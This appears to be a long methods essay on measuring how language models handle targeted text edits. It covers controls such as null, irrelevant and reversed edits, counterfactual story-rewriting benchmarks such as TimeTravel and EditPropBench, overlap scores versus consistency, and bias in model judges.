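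Narrower instructions don't solve the problem. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives and 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns. One student had argued that America was not ready because the perks did not outweigh the "persistent cons". Asked only to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and still concluded that America was not ready. The expert's comments may have prompted some of the rewriting, but the expert would hardly have asked for a reason that contradicts the essay's conclusion.

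An experimenter should therefore check the null edit for contradictions as well as changes of style. The null edit should use the same wording as the real edit. For example, she can ask for a version in which the keeper is Marta, who has sharp eyesight, when this is already true in the original.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a similar baseline to study models that stand in for survey respondents. It changes one field of a respondent's profile, such as gender, and compares the shift in the answers with the shift from running the unchanged profile again. With 100 respondents, the repeats alone gave an average effect size of about 0.09.

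### Irrelevant edits, nonsense names and reversed edits

An irrelevant edit, such as changing Marta's hair from grey to red, shows how a model responds to being asked for any change at all, which a null edit can't show. If the model drops the green hull as often after this edit as it does after Marta becomes blind, her blindness isn't the reason the hull disappears.

*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) used a comparable control on search systems that rank professional profiles. Besides swapping people's names, the researchers replaced "dedicated" with "committed", and Harvard with Stanford. They cautioned that institutions may also carry social associations. Hair colour can as well, so the changed detail should be one that nothing else in the story depends on.

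The same researchers replaced Emily with invented names such as Zephyrox and Quorveline. If a nonsense name changes a story as much as a familiar one, the familiar name's associations can't be the whole cause. But the researchers point out that this swap also removes a recognisable name. Zephyrox sounds like a name from a fantasy novel, which could change the story's genre. A plainer invented name, such as Belna, is less likely to do that.

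Finally, the experimenter can reverse the edit and see whether the source text returns. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models this way on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and fiction. Each task had an exact inverse. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. Every step took place in a new session, so the model could not refer to the original. A program written for each field then compared the returned document with the original and gave it a score out of 100.

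| Model | After one round trip | After ten round trips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |

The 19 models lost, on average, about half the document over ten round trips. Most of the loss came from occasional large failures, so a few successful round trips prove little. Document length also affected the loss. On documents of about 1,000 tokens, which are longer than Marta's story, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 after one round trip and 91.4 after ten.

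A perfect return doesn't mean that the first edit was good. Laban and colleagues note that a model could score 100 by returning its input unchanged both times. They had another model check 12,409 steps and found that the models had attempted the task, at least in part, in 93.8 per cent of them. A round trip also can't show which of the two steps caused an error. Laban and colleagues excluded open-ended changes of style because these have no unique inverse.

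Most story edits have no unique inverse either. Suppose a story mentions a trawler's green hull, and a model correctly rewrites it so that Marta is blind and recognizes the trawler by the knock of its engine. If a second request restores her eyesight, she can still hear the engine, so nothing has to change back. In a new conversation, the model has no way to know that the hull was green. But if the first rewrite wrongly kept the green hull, the second could reproduce the source text perfectly.

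The reversed edit is therefore a poor test of required changes. It is more useful for checking protected text, since the tide, the bread and the six rescued men should stay the same through both rewrites. It should be compared with two null edits in a row, so that both conditions involve two rewrites.

### How the wording of the instruction sets the result

The instructions "change only what must change" and "make other changes if you think they help" set different tasks. A model that gives Marta a dog has made a mistake under the first instruction but not under the second, where the experimenter can fault only contradictions and changes to things the model was explicitly told to keep. Benzon used both kinds of wording, so his rewrites are hard to compare.

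An instruction can also be too strict. If the experimenter writes "change only Marta's eyesight", a model that keeps the green hull has done exactly what it was asked. The experimenter could instead write "Rewrite the story so that the keeper is blind. Make any other changes the story then needs to stay consistent, and leave everything else word for word." This is clear, but it hints that the edit has consequences, so it tests only whether the model can find them when told to look. To test whether the model looks without being told, the experimenter can write "Rewrite the story with a blind keeper".

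The best measurements of how much it helps to tell a model to preserve the original come from computer code, where researchers can know the smallest correct edit. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to repair them. For one bug with a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. On average, the models' working repairs changed about 20 per cent more of the function than the smallest fix did. Adding the instruction "keep as much of the original code as possible" cut this excess to about 13 per cent and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points.

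The instruction to preserve the text reduced excess editing in all 50 combinations of model and settings that Zhu and colleagues tried, but by only about a third on average. In stories, it might also keep a model from making required changes, a problem it didn't cause in their code. Each planted bug needed a change of no more than two lines, whereas a required change in a story can come several sentences after the target edit. An experimenter should use the same wording in every condition, including the null edit, and test a second wording separately.

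### Where the source text comes from

A model may recognise a famous story and recall it instead of relying on the text it is given. In *Beyond Math*, an EACL conference paper, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) gave three older models 200 passages from 40 novels, films and television series and asked where each came from. GPT-4o was right 98 per cent of the time with the original names, 56 per cent with other English names and 40 per cent with Chinese names. With Chinese names, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 94 to 24 per cent and DeepSeek V3 from 96 to 32 per cent.

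Jiang and Ferraro then replaced the main characters' names in six tests of character understanding. When the models had to guess who was speaking in a television scene, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.2 to 32.0 per cent, and Llama's and DeepSeek's roughly halved. Accuracy fell less when the models had to recognise personality traits in novels, by four percentage points each for GPT-4o and DeepSeek and by 16 for Llama. The researchers concluded that the models had depended heavily on memorised text.

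Some of that drop may have other causes. Knowing how Monica from *Friends* talks is a legitimate way to identify her lines, and a new name makes that knowledge harder to use. The paper says that the Chinese names kept the characters' genders, but its list renames Monica as Bojing, and GPT-4 then called Bojing "he". Three people answered 100 of the questions, and their accuracy changed by less than three points with the new names. But they had just answered the same questions with the original names, so this is a weak check.

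New names don't reliably disguise a famous story in an editing test. If a model turns Little Red Riding Hood into a boy, it can draw on the original and perhaps on published retellings in its training data, so both mistakes and good repairs may come from one of those versions. It is safer to write a new story and keep it off the internet.

Using a story by the model itself, as Benzon did with Aurora, avoids the problem of a famous original. But such a story is typical of what the model writes, so a protected sentence may reappear because the model would have written it anyway. Van Nuenen found signs of this typicality when he measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small early model. GPT-5.4's rewrites were more predictable than the human narratives, with an average perplexity of 17.7 compared with 22.8. His more formal source texts, which were already closer to the models' usual style, also changed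 less than the Reddit posts. A model's own story would therefore probably change less in a null edit than someone else's.

Unusual details are useful in any source text. A model that was no longer using the story could still write that everyone lived happily ever after, but it would be unlikely to write that the supply boat brought paraffin every second Friday.

### A worked design for one swap

Suppose an experimenter wants to test whether the model tracks the keeper's sight by replacing Marta, a sharp-eyed woman, with Tomas, a man blind since birth. The experimenter adds a sentence to the source text after the one about Marta's eyesight, "She had grey hair and said little," so that there is also a hair colour and a trait to change. The experimenter labels every sentence before running anything, and uses the long instruction above with a different keeper each time.

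The "sight details" in the table are the keeper seeing the trawler and recognising its green hull.

| Condition | Keeper requested | What stays fixed | Result that would count against tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null edit | Marta, sharp-eyed | Everything | The sight details change as often as they do for a blind keeper |
| Irrelevant edit | Marta with red hair | Name, gender, trait, sight | Red hair affects the sight details as much as blindness does |
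| Trait only | Marta, who never stops talking | Name, gender, hair, sight | Talkativeness affects them as much as blindness does |
| Name only | Greta | Gender, hair, trait, sight | A new name affects them as much as blindness does |
| Nonsense name | Belna, a woman | Gender, hair, trait, sight | An invented name affects them as much as blindness does |
| Name and gender | Tomas, sharp-eyed | Hair, trait, sight | Making the keeper a man affects them as much as blindness does |
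| Ability only | Marta, blind since birth | Name, gender, hair, trait | The sight details stay without an explanation, or protected text fares worse than in the null edit |
| Full swap | Tomas, blind since birth | Hair, trait | The same failures as for blind Marta |
| Reversed edit | Blind Tomas changed back to sharp-eyed Marta, in a new conversation | Hair, trait | The keeper still can't see, or protected text fares worse than after two null edits |

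Four of these conditions cover Marta and Tomas, each with and without sight. If the model removes the green hull for a blind Marta but keeps it for a blind Tomas, its handling of blindness depends on the keeper's name or gender, and neither should matter. The full swap alone could not reveal this.

Every request except the reversal starts from the same source text, and each runs in a new conversation with the same model and settings. The experimenter repeats each request many times, then repeats the experiment with other stories, because a model might correctly change a hull to green in one story but leave a blind keeper reading a handwritten letter in another.

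## Rewriting a story with as few changes as possible

In the lighthouse design, the experimenter has to decide what the target edit requires of each sentence. Research on counterfactual story rewriting uses human corrections instead of labels, and a program compares a language model's rewrite with those corrections. This is stricter than a check for consistency because it penalizes even harmless optional changes.

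### The TimeTravel stories

Qin and colleagues use five-sentence stories, s₁ to s₅. The first sentence sets the scene, s₂ adds the situation, and s₃ to s₅ are the ending. The target edit replaces s₂ with a conflicting sentence, s₂′. The model must then write a new ending that fits s₁ and s₂′ and differs as little as possible from the old one. In the standard example, Pierre switches from vampire to werewolf. A werewolf in a black cape is not strictly a contradiction, so even here, replacing the cape makes the ending more fitting but isn't required for consistency.

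The dataset, TimeTravel, takes its source texts from ROCStories, a collection of about 100,000 everyday stories. Paid online workers wrote the replacement sentences under three rules:

1. s₂′ must be on the same topic as s₂.
2. It must fit s₁, so that a coherent story can follow.
3. It must make at least one sentence of the old ending inappropriate.

A second group of workers checked each new sentence against these rules and then corrected the ending. They produced 29,849 rewritten endings, of which 16,752 are for training models. Each of the 1,871 test stories has four rewritten endings. *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2021) compared the models' endings with three of these and used the fourth to show how well a person scores.

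Several references are needed because a story can have several good corrections. In one source text, Ana has her baby's ears pierced and puts diamond studs in them. After the target edit, she dislikes the idea of piercing, and the worker had her stick tiny diamond stickers on the ears instead. Another worker could reasonably have dropped the jewellery. Nobody proved that any of the workers' endings was the smallest possible correction. *Minimal* usually has a looser meaning in such work. For example, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) calls one edit more minimal than another if it preserves more of the input.

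### How the 2019 models did

Qin and colleagues tested 14 versions of GPT and GPT-2, early models from OpenAI. Workers rated 100 endings from each version on a three-point scale. They judged whether the ending kept to the details of s₁, whether its plot was relevant to the old ending, and whether it respected the changed sentence.

| Version | Given the old ending? | Details of s₁ | Old plot | Changed sentence |
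|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, no further training | No | 2.44 | 1.62 | 2.05 |
| GPT-2 medium, trained on ROCStories | No | 2.58 | 1.79 | 2.07 |
| GPT-2 medium, trained to reproduce old endings | Yes | 2.78 | 2.60 | 1.66 |
| GPT-2 medium, trained on human rewrites | Yes | 2.75 | 2.62 | 1.82 |
| GPT, trained on human rewrites | Yes | 2.63 | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| People | Yes | 2.83 | 2.55 | 2.52 |

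The model versions that were given the old ending preserved its plot even better than people did, but they often ignored the changed sentence. Even after training on thousands of human corrections, they had not learned when to depart from the source text.

Some outputs show that the models learned to use words that fit the edit without keeping the story consistent. In one source text, Rob trips over another player in a soccer match, apologises when the player gets angry, and goes on to play the best game of his life. The target edit has Rob take up the guitar. GPT-2 medium, trained on human rewrites, wrote that he "accidentally tripped over the guitar during the song", that "the other person was mad", and that he played the best song of his life. The new words all relate to music, but the model kept the angry person from the soccer match without introducing them or keeping the collision that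 explained the anger.

In another story, the narrator asks Carly for a date and she says they should just stay friends. In the same model's rewrite, the narrator texts her that "we should just stay friends soon", and Carly asks why. The model pasted her words into his message, so she questions what was originally her own suggestion.

### Why copying scores so well

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers mostly use overlap scores. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a rewrite shares with the reference endings. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Qin and colleagues compared both scores with human ratings of 800 endings, 300 written by people and 500 by models. BLEU correlated at 0.68 with the rating for the old plot but at −0.18 with the rating for the changed sentence. ROUGE-L correlated at 0.75 and −0.14.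 BERTScore, which compares words using a neural network's representation of their meaning, did slightly better on the changed sentence, at 0.11. GPT trained on human rewrites scored higher on BLEU than people did, 80 to 65.

A short version of the lighthouse story, in which the edit again makes Marta blind, shows how this happens. The old ending is: "One evening she saw a trawler near the reef. She radioed the coastguard. The lifeboat saved all six men." Suppose the only reference ending replaces "saw" with "heard". ROUGE-L, as a percentage, is twice the length of the shared series divided by the total number of words in the two endings.

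| Ending | Consistent? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| One evening she saw a trawler near the reef. She radioed the coastguard. The lifeboat saved all six men. | No | 95 |
| One evening her nephew saw a trawler near the reef. She radioed the coastguard. The lifeboat saved all six men. | Yes | 87 |
| Cries woke her that night. She rang the bell until a boat came. Everyone survived. | Yes | 12 |

The plain copy gets the highest score because it shares 18 of its 19 words with the reference. The version with the nephew makes the required change and leaves the protected text alone, but it scores lower because the reference uses a different fix. The fresh ending introduces no contradictions but keeps almost none of the original text.

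Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting and Improving the Causal Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, express the trade-off as a quantity to maximise:

P(new ending | s₁, s₂′) + λ × similarity(new ending, old ending)

The first term is the probability of the new ending given the changed opening, and λ is a weight. A very large λ favours a copy of the original ending, and a λ of zero favours whatever ending is most probable after s₂′. But no value of λ can guarantee a good rewrite, because λ controls only how many words change, and a good rewrite depends on changing the right ones. Words count about equally towards similarity, so changing "saw" lowers similarity about as much as changing "six", although the target edit requires only one of these changes.

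The same tension appears outside stories. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. They then asked each model to change the details so that its own prediction would flip. On average, 97 per cent of the changes worked, but only 36 per cent did when the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work. This task is harder in one respect, because the model has to predict its own answers. Asking for small changes does not always make the result worse, as Zhu and colleagues showed with code repairs.

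### EDUCAT: finding the words to change

Chen and colleagues tried to locate the required changes directly. Their program, EDUCAT, starts from the old ending and edits it word by word, without training on human rewrites. For each word, it uses GPT-2 to compute a ratio:

P(word | s₁, s₂, earlier words of the ending) ÷ P(word | s₁, s₂′, earlier words of the ending)

Suppose GPT-2 gives "saw" a probability of 0.10 when Marta has sharp eyes and 0.02 when she is blind, a ratio of 5. If "reef" is equally probable in both cases, its ratio is 1. EDUCAT converts the ratios into probabilities for choosing where to edit, so it will usually pick "saw".

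EDUCAT then replaces the word, deletes it or inserts another, with equal probability. A second language model, RoBERTa, proposes any new word. EDUCAT accepts or rejects the edit at random, and is more likely to accept it if the ending is fluent and has become more probable under s₂′ relative to s₂. After 100 rounds, it returns the best version.

Chen and colleagues based the ratio on the causal risk ratio from epidemiology, which compares the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment. In a story, the "treatment" is the changed sentence. They assumed that nothing except s₁ influences both the second sentence and the ending, which let them compute the ratio from two ordinary GPT-2 probabilities. EDUCAT therefore measures how the changed sentence affects GPT-2's predictions, which may reflect cause and effect or only which words tend to occur together.

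The researchers trained a classifier, ENTScore, to estimate whether an ending follows from the changed sentence. To score both sides of the trade-off, they combined its score with BLEU in a harmonic mean, 2 × BLEU × ENTScore ÷ (BLEU + ENTScore), which stays low if either score is low.

| Method | BLEU | ENTScore | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, writing a fresh ending | 1.4 | 54.2 | 2.7 |
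| GPT-2 medium, trained to reproduce old endings | 76.4 | 18.0 | 29.1 |
| DELOREAN | 23.9 | 51.4 | 32.6 |
| EDUCAT | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.3 |
| GPT-2 medium, trained on human rewrites | 76.4 | 35.1 | 48.1 |
| People | 64.8 | 80.6 | 71.8 |

DELOREAN, the method of *Back to the Future* (2020), repeatedly adjusts a new ending to keep it close to the old one. EDUCAT had the best balance among methods that used no human rewrites, but its causal estimate contributed little, since removing the ratio for choosing words lowered its harmonic mean only from 37.3 to 35.2. When judges compared endings for coherence, they preferred the human one in 64 per cent of cases and EDUCAT's in 12 per cent. These results show how hard the problem was for models of GPT-2's size, but they are weak evidence about models today.

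### DTO and the newer models

The old and new endings usually differ in only a few words, so a model trained in the ordinary way can do well on most words just by copying the old ending. Girard and Piccardi (*DTO*, 2026) tried to correct this with a "differentiable training objective", which they applied to BART, a small language model with 406 million parameters.

At each position in the new ending, BART gives every word a probability. Picking one word would break the chain of calculation that training uses to adjust the weights. DTO instead averages the numerical representations of all the words, weighted by their probabilities. A second copy of BART, whose weights stay fixed, takes this blurred ending as input and computes how probable it makes the human ending. The training loss is

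L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | blurred ending, earlier words of the human ending)

where yₜ is word t of the human ending and T is its length. Training changes the first model's weights to reduce L.

Girard and Piccardi also proposed a score called delta, which is a rewrite's similarity to the human ending minus its similarity to the old one. With ROUGE-L as the measure of similarity, delta is about −5 for the copied lighthouse ending, −5 for the version with the nephew and 0 for the fresh ending. Delta alone therefore gives the highest score to the rewrite that kept almost nothing. To prevent this, they add the similarity to the human ending to delta. The totals are 89, 82 and 12, so the inconsistent copy again scores highest.

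The table gives their ROUGE-L results on TimeTravel. The last column follows by arithmetic from the two scores they published.

| Model | Overlap with human ending | Overlap with old ending |
|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary training | 60.9 | 76.5 |
| BART, trained with DTO | 61.5 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o, no example | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no example | 22.2 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given a similar solved example | 50.7 | 57.5 |

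DTO improved on ordinary training by 0.6 points, and BART still stayed close to the old ending. GPT-4o scored lower because it wrote more freely, not because it made more mistakes. No people rated the endings. GPT-4o and Gemini were also limited to about 50 tokens, which cut off at least one answer mid-story.

One of their examples shows why ratings were needed. In the source text, Ashley passes Julie the ball and Julie scores the winning goal. The target edit puts Julie in the stands. GPT-4o, given a similar solved example, wrote that Ashley "passed her the ball" and that the shot went wide. "Her" most naturally refers to Julie, who is now a spectator and shouldn't be receiving a pass. Yet this ending scored 66.7 on ROUGE-L, higher than the 62.7 for DTO's consistent ending, in which Julie cheers from the stands.

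In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) add consistency ratings for newer open models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate each ending from 1 to 3 on how well it avoided contradiction. They trained two of the versions with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward.

| Llama 3.1 8B | BLEU (out of 1) | Logic rating |
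|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.340 | 2.74 |
| Trained on human rewrites | 0.810 | 2.32 |
| Rewarded for ROUGE-L | 0.855 | 2.01 |
| Rewarded for a complete plot structure | 0.087 | 2.79 |
| Human endings | not given | 2.88 |

The version with the most overlap had the lowest logic rating. Training on human rewrites also raised overlap and lowered the logic rating in Qwen 3 8B and Olmo 3 7B, though only slightly in Qwen. In the target edit for one test story, Kimmy's plane crashes and everyone on board dies. The Llama version trained on human rewrites still copied the old ending, in which Kimmy visits museums in Paris and is "very excited". That amounts to a plot hole, the kind of error that other researchers create on purpose by editing stories.

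A new ending can also contradict the story. The Qwen version rewarded for plot structure wrote that Kimmy "miraculously" survived the crash that had killed everyone.

The logic ratings are rough. When three of the researchers rated 200 endings, each one's ratings correlated on average at only 0.24 with the median of the other two. They disagreed, for example, about a story in which Evan forgets his money but looks around the shop for something else he can afford. One assumed that Evan had forgotten only the large sum for a bicycle, while another called the scene impossible. The ratings also don't take into account whether the old wording was kept, so a high score doesn't mean that a model solved the original task.

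Girard and Piccardi acknowledge that they did not test GPT-5 or Gemini 3, and Liu, Muston and colleagues trained only small models. All of these models are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. A fair test of the strongest models would have people judge both consistency and unnecessary changes, ideally sentence by sentence.

### Does minimal rewriting require causal understanding?

Qin and colleagues argued that a model must understand what drives a story to make it consistent using minimal edits. The task does rule out two shortcuts. The third rule for s₂′ means that copying the original ending won't work, and the limit on edits prevents the model from writing a new story in which the problem never arises. The model has to find the details that depend on the changed sentence, which people often do by thinking about causes.

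Liu, Yin and colleagues repeated this argument in 2025 and took higher overlap scores as evidence of better causal reasoning, but their own human ratings undercut that reading. When they presented the task to the model Mixtral as computer code instead of plain text, its BLEU score rose from 37.6 to 52.0. Judges preferred the code version for preserving the old ending in 51 per cent of cases, against 10.5 per cent for the text version. For coherence, the figures were 23 and 21.5 per cent. Mixtral had mostly become better at keeping the old ending unchanged. Another model, Qwen1.5, improved from 0.0 to 63.4 when the researchers added a single solved example to the plain-text prompt. It is unlikely to have learned about causes from one story, so the example probably showed it what kind of answer they wanted.

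The best reply to the causal argument is that a model can often make the right edit by knowing which words go together. It can pair capes with vampires and fur with werewolves without knowing why they go together. Chen, Singh and colleagues similarly say in *CounterBench* that models often rely on prior knowledge in tests of everyday causal reasoning. Many required changes also don't involve causes. Knowing what "killed everyone on board" means is enough to see that Kimmy is dead and can't enjoy the museums.

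TimeTravel also leaves out a step that stricter counterfactual questions require, which is to infer hidden facts from what happened and then hold them fixed. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests models on this step using programs with a hidden number. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to 1 and gets −1. A model asked what the program would have produced from 3 must first work out that the hidden number is −2, and then answer 1. A story rewrite rarely has a single answer like this. For example, the source text doesn't determine whether Ana would have bought stickers.

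A low score doesn't show that a model lacks understanding. Given no example, GPT-4o correctly put Julie in the stands and had her team win, then added that she was "ecstatic for her teammates' victory". The extra words fit her new role but lowered the overlap score.

A better test would use stories in which the usual associations give the wrong answer. Suppose the rule in s₁ is that vampires in Pierre's town wear brown sweaters and werewolves wear black capes. Pierre dresses as a vampire and buys a brown sweater, and the target edit makes him a werewolf. A model that used the story's rule would change the sweater to a black cape, while one that relied on the usual associations would have no reason to change it, because a brown sweater already suits a werewolf.

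## Measuring whether a change reaches every sentence that depends on it

An overlap score can't show which words a rewrite needed to change. But an experimenter who builds the source text from a list of facts knows which sentences depend on each fact and can check them one at a time. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) applies this method to imitation research papers instead of stories.

### A graph of facts

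Each paper starts as a fact graph, a diagram that connects every fact to the sentences that depend on it and to any other facts that follow from it. In one paper, a dataset contains 215 documents, so it is "medium-scale". The target edit lowers the number to 80, which makes the dataset "small-scale". Every sentence connected to either fact has to change, and the rest is protected text.

A program writes the paper from the graph and records the connections as it goes. Because its prose is stiff, a language model, gpt-5-mini, then rephrases each sentence, and an automatic check confirms that the facts have survived. The test has 122 items, each consisting of a paper and a target edit, and draws on 89 different papers. Each item has between 10 and 21 required changes. There are 1,907 in all, of four kinds:

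| Kind of required change | Example of the old wording | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated number | "215 paper-like documents" | 1,239 |
| Standard label | "medium-scale" | 226 |
| Close paraphrase | "of intermediate scope" | 168 |
| Free paraphrase | "neither tiny nor sprawling" | 274 |

If a model replaces every 215 with 80 and changes nothing else, the paper will still describe its 80 documents as "a few hundred items". That phrase contains no number to search for, so the model has to notice that it refers to the size of the dataset. Kruthof treats the two kinds of paraphrase as the hard cases. Together with 19 similar sentences that the edit requires the model to delete, they total 461.

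### Scoring a small rewrite

Suppose a museum calls a collection small if it has fewer than 100 letters and medium-sized if it has 100 to 500. The experimenter asks a model to edit an invented description of a collection, changing the number of letters it holds from 215 to 80.

| | Source text | Class | Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The archive holds 215 letters. | Target edit | The archive holds 80 letters. | Correct |
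| 2 | Volunteers have scanned all 215. | Required change | Volunteers have scanned all 80. | Correct |
| 3 | It is a medium-sized collection. | Required change | It is a small collection. | Correct |
| 4 | Its middling size puts it in the museum's second category. | Required change | Its middling size puts it in the museum's second category. | Missed |
| 5 | Readers can expect a few hundred envelopes. | Required change | Readers can expect a few hundred envelopes. | Missed |
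| 6 | Most of the letters are in Danish. | Protected text | Most of the letters are in Danish. | Kept |
| 7 | The oldest dates from 1871. | Protected text | (missing) | Damaged |
| 8 | The reading room closes on Mondays. | Protected text | The reading room closes on Mondays. | Kept |
| 9 | Visitors may use only pencils. | Protected text | Visitors may use only pencils. | Kept |

Kruthof uses three main scores, each a simple fraction:

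- Local edit success (LES) is the share of target sentences that the model changed correctly. Here it is 1 out of 1, or 100 per cent.
- Edit-ripple adherence (ERA) is the share of required changes that the model made correctly. Here it is 2 out of 4, or 50 per cent.
- The collateral damage rate (CDR) is the share of protected sentences that the model damaged. Here it is 1 out of 4, or 25 per cent.

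A fourth score measures how far success on the requested edit exceeds the consistency of the whole text:

CCG = max(0, LES − GCS) × σ((LES − 0.7) / 0.05)

Kruthof gives no formula for GCS, the global consistency score, so this example uses the share of sentences 1 to 5 that are correct, which is 0.6. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1, and here it equals 0.998. The gap is therefore (1 − 0.6) × 0.998, or about 0.40. The gap is large because the model changed the number but did not update some of the statements that follow from it.

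The σ term shrinks the gap for models that rarely make the requested edit. It halves the gap at an LES of 0.7 and nearly removes it at much lower scores. A model that returns the source text unchanged has an LES of zero and therefore a gap of zero, the same gap as a perfect rewrite, so the gap is informative only alongside a high LES. ERA similarly has to be read alongside CDR, because a model could make every required change and still ruin the protected text.

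### What the models missed

In the results from May 2026, five systems made between 14.8 and 70.5 per cent of the required changes in the hard cases, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest. In these runs, each model returned the whole revised paper. Kruthof also had Opus write a short plan before revising, which lowered its score from 70.5 to 55.5 per cent. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts for Opus.

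| Kind of required change | Made when editing directly | Made when planning first |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated number | 100% | 99.4% |
| Standard label | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Close paraphrase | 72.6% | 60.1% |
| Free paraphrase | 70.1% | 51.5% |

Opus changed every repeated number when it edited directly, so it had understood the request. Its failures were mostly sentences that it left unchanged. In one item, a dataset grew from 90 documents to 195, but the paper still described it as "limited to a focused handful of items".

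When Opus planned its edits first, it missed 106 paraphrases that it had corrected when editing directly, and corrected only 34 that it had missed. The smaller gpt-5-mini also lost many more paraphrases than numbers or labels. Kruthof suggests three possible reasons: the plans may have left out some of the sentences, the models may have become too cautious when carrying them out, or the added text may have used up room. The data don't show which is correct. If incomplete plans are the cause, a model rewriting the lighthouse story could list "saw" as a word to change, leave out the green hull, and then change only what it had listed.

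Kruthof also scored a second set of papers, counting the easy and hard changes together. Another round of rephrasing made the hard sentences too varied to find with a list of synonyms.

| System | How it edited | Required changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Find-and-replace program | Replaced numbers and labels | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Returned only the changed sentences | 77.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | Planned first | 82.7% |
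| Llama 3.3 70B | Returned the whole paper | 86.7% |
| gpt-5-mini | Returned the whole paper | 90.4% |

The find-and-replace program does well because about three quarters of the required changes are repeated numbers or standard labels. A model that made all of these and 60 per cent of the remaining, harder changes would score about 90 per cent, so a model can score highly and still miss many paraphrases. The table also doesn't rank the models fairly, because they didn't all edit in the same way.

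In *What Else Needs Fixing?*, Kikuta (2026) later found the same tendency to change too little. The test gave six models records that a user and a model had built up in conversation, such as travel plans and invoices. In one example, the user says that a trip begins on 14 May and asks for a flight two days later and a museum visit six days after the start. When the user moves the start to 17 May, the flight and museum visit should move too. The finished plan contains only the dates, so a model has to check the conversation to learn which ones depend on the start.

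With both the record and the conversation, the models made exactly the right changes in 68.3 to 93.0 per cent of tasks. Most of their errors were missed changes. Kikuta also combined five attempts at each task and kept only the changes that appeared in all five. This lowered the success rate by 13 to 21 percentage points, because the models had found different necessary changes in different attempts.

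### How far to trust the scorer

Kruthof scores each required change in two steps. A program first checks that the sentence contains the new value or an approved synonym and that the old value is gone. If the sentence fails this test, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges three times whether it now expresses the new fact. For example, in one item the number of tested models falls from six to four, and Opus changes "intermediate coverage" to "narrow coverage". The correction is good, but the program doesn't match the wording.

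Of the 325 hard changes that Opus got right, the program recognised 30 and the judge accepted the other 295, so the figure of 70.5 per cent depends largely on the judge. The scorer also gives no credit for 17 sentences that Opus correctly deleted. Counting these would raise the figure to about 74 per cent.

#### Trivial strategies and other judges

Kruthof ran several trivial strategies through the scorer to see whether a careless model could get a good score. They included copying the paper unchanged, correcting only some of the sentences, adding vague hedges and returning nothing. A program that corrected only the target sentences made 4.1 per cent of the required changes, compared with 75.0 per cent for find-and-replace. No strategy got undue credit in the completed checks, but the checks on cutting the paper short and on copying three quarters of it were inconclusive for the full set.

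The judge also wrongly reported damage in one of 122 exact copies. Kruthof then loosened the limit for that check from 5 to 10 per cent. One false alarm in 122 is a small error, but changing the limit after seeing the result makes the check less convincing.

Kruthof compared Sonnet with judges from two other model families, Llama and Qwen, on 80 prepared sentences. All three were correct on all 20 sentences that tested required changes and on 90 to 95 per cent of the 60 that tested protected text. When a Llama judge rescored some of the systems, their order stayed the same. This supports the ranking more than the percentages, because a lenient judge could raise every score without changing the order.

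#### What the human raters agreed on

Kruthof and an outside volunteer also rated 64 sentences. The paper reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On 30 hard sentences, Sonnet and the volunteer had a kappa of 0.87 on whether the revised sentence expressed the new fact, which is strong agreement, though from a small sample.

The raters also judged whether each sentence should have changed, and on this question the two people had a kappa of −0.04. Kappa can fall to zero even when people usually agree, if nearly all their answers are the same, so this doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, but it doesn't support them either. Some of the labels are disputable, since a reader could reasonably call a dataset of 80 documents "neither tiny nor sprawling". If so, keeping the phrase is harmless, and the scorer counts an optional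 change as required.

#### A judge from the same family

Sonnet and Opus both come from Anthropic, so Sonnet may judge Opus too leniently. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that give yes-or-no verdicts, much as Sonnet does here. When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. Judges also favoured other models from their own family. A panel of judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

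Pombal and colleagues used requirements that a program could check, such as avoiding commas. This avoids a weakness that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) identifies in earlier studies, where a judge that preferred its own answers may have been right. The self-preference bias varied with the task. On programming tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own failures 1.78 times as often as those of unrelated models, but on simple writing instructions the ratio was 0.98.

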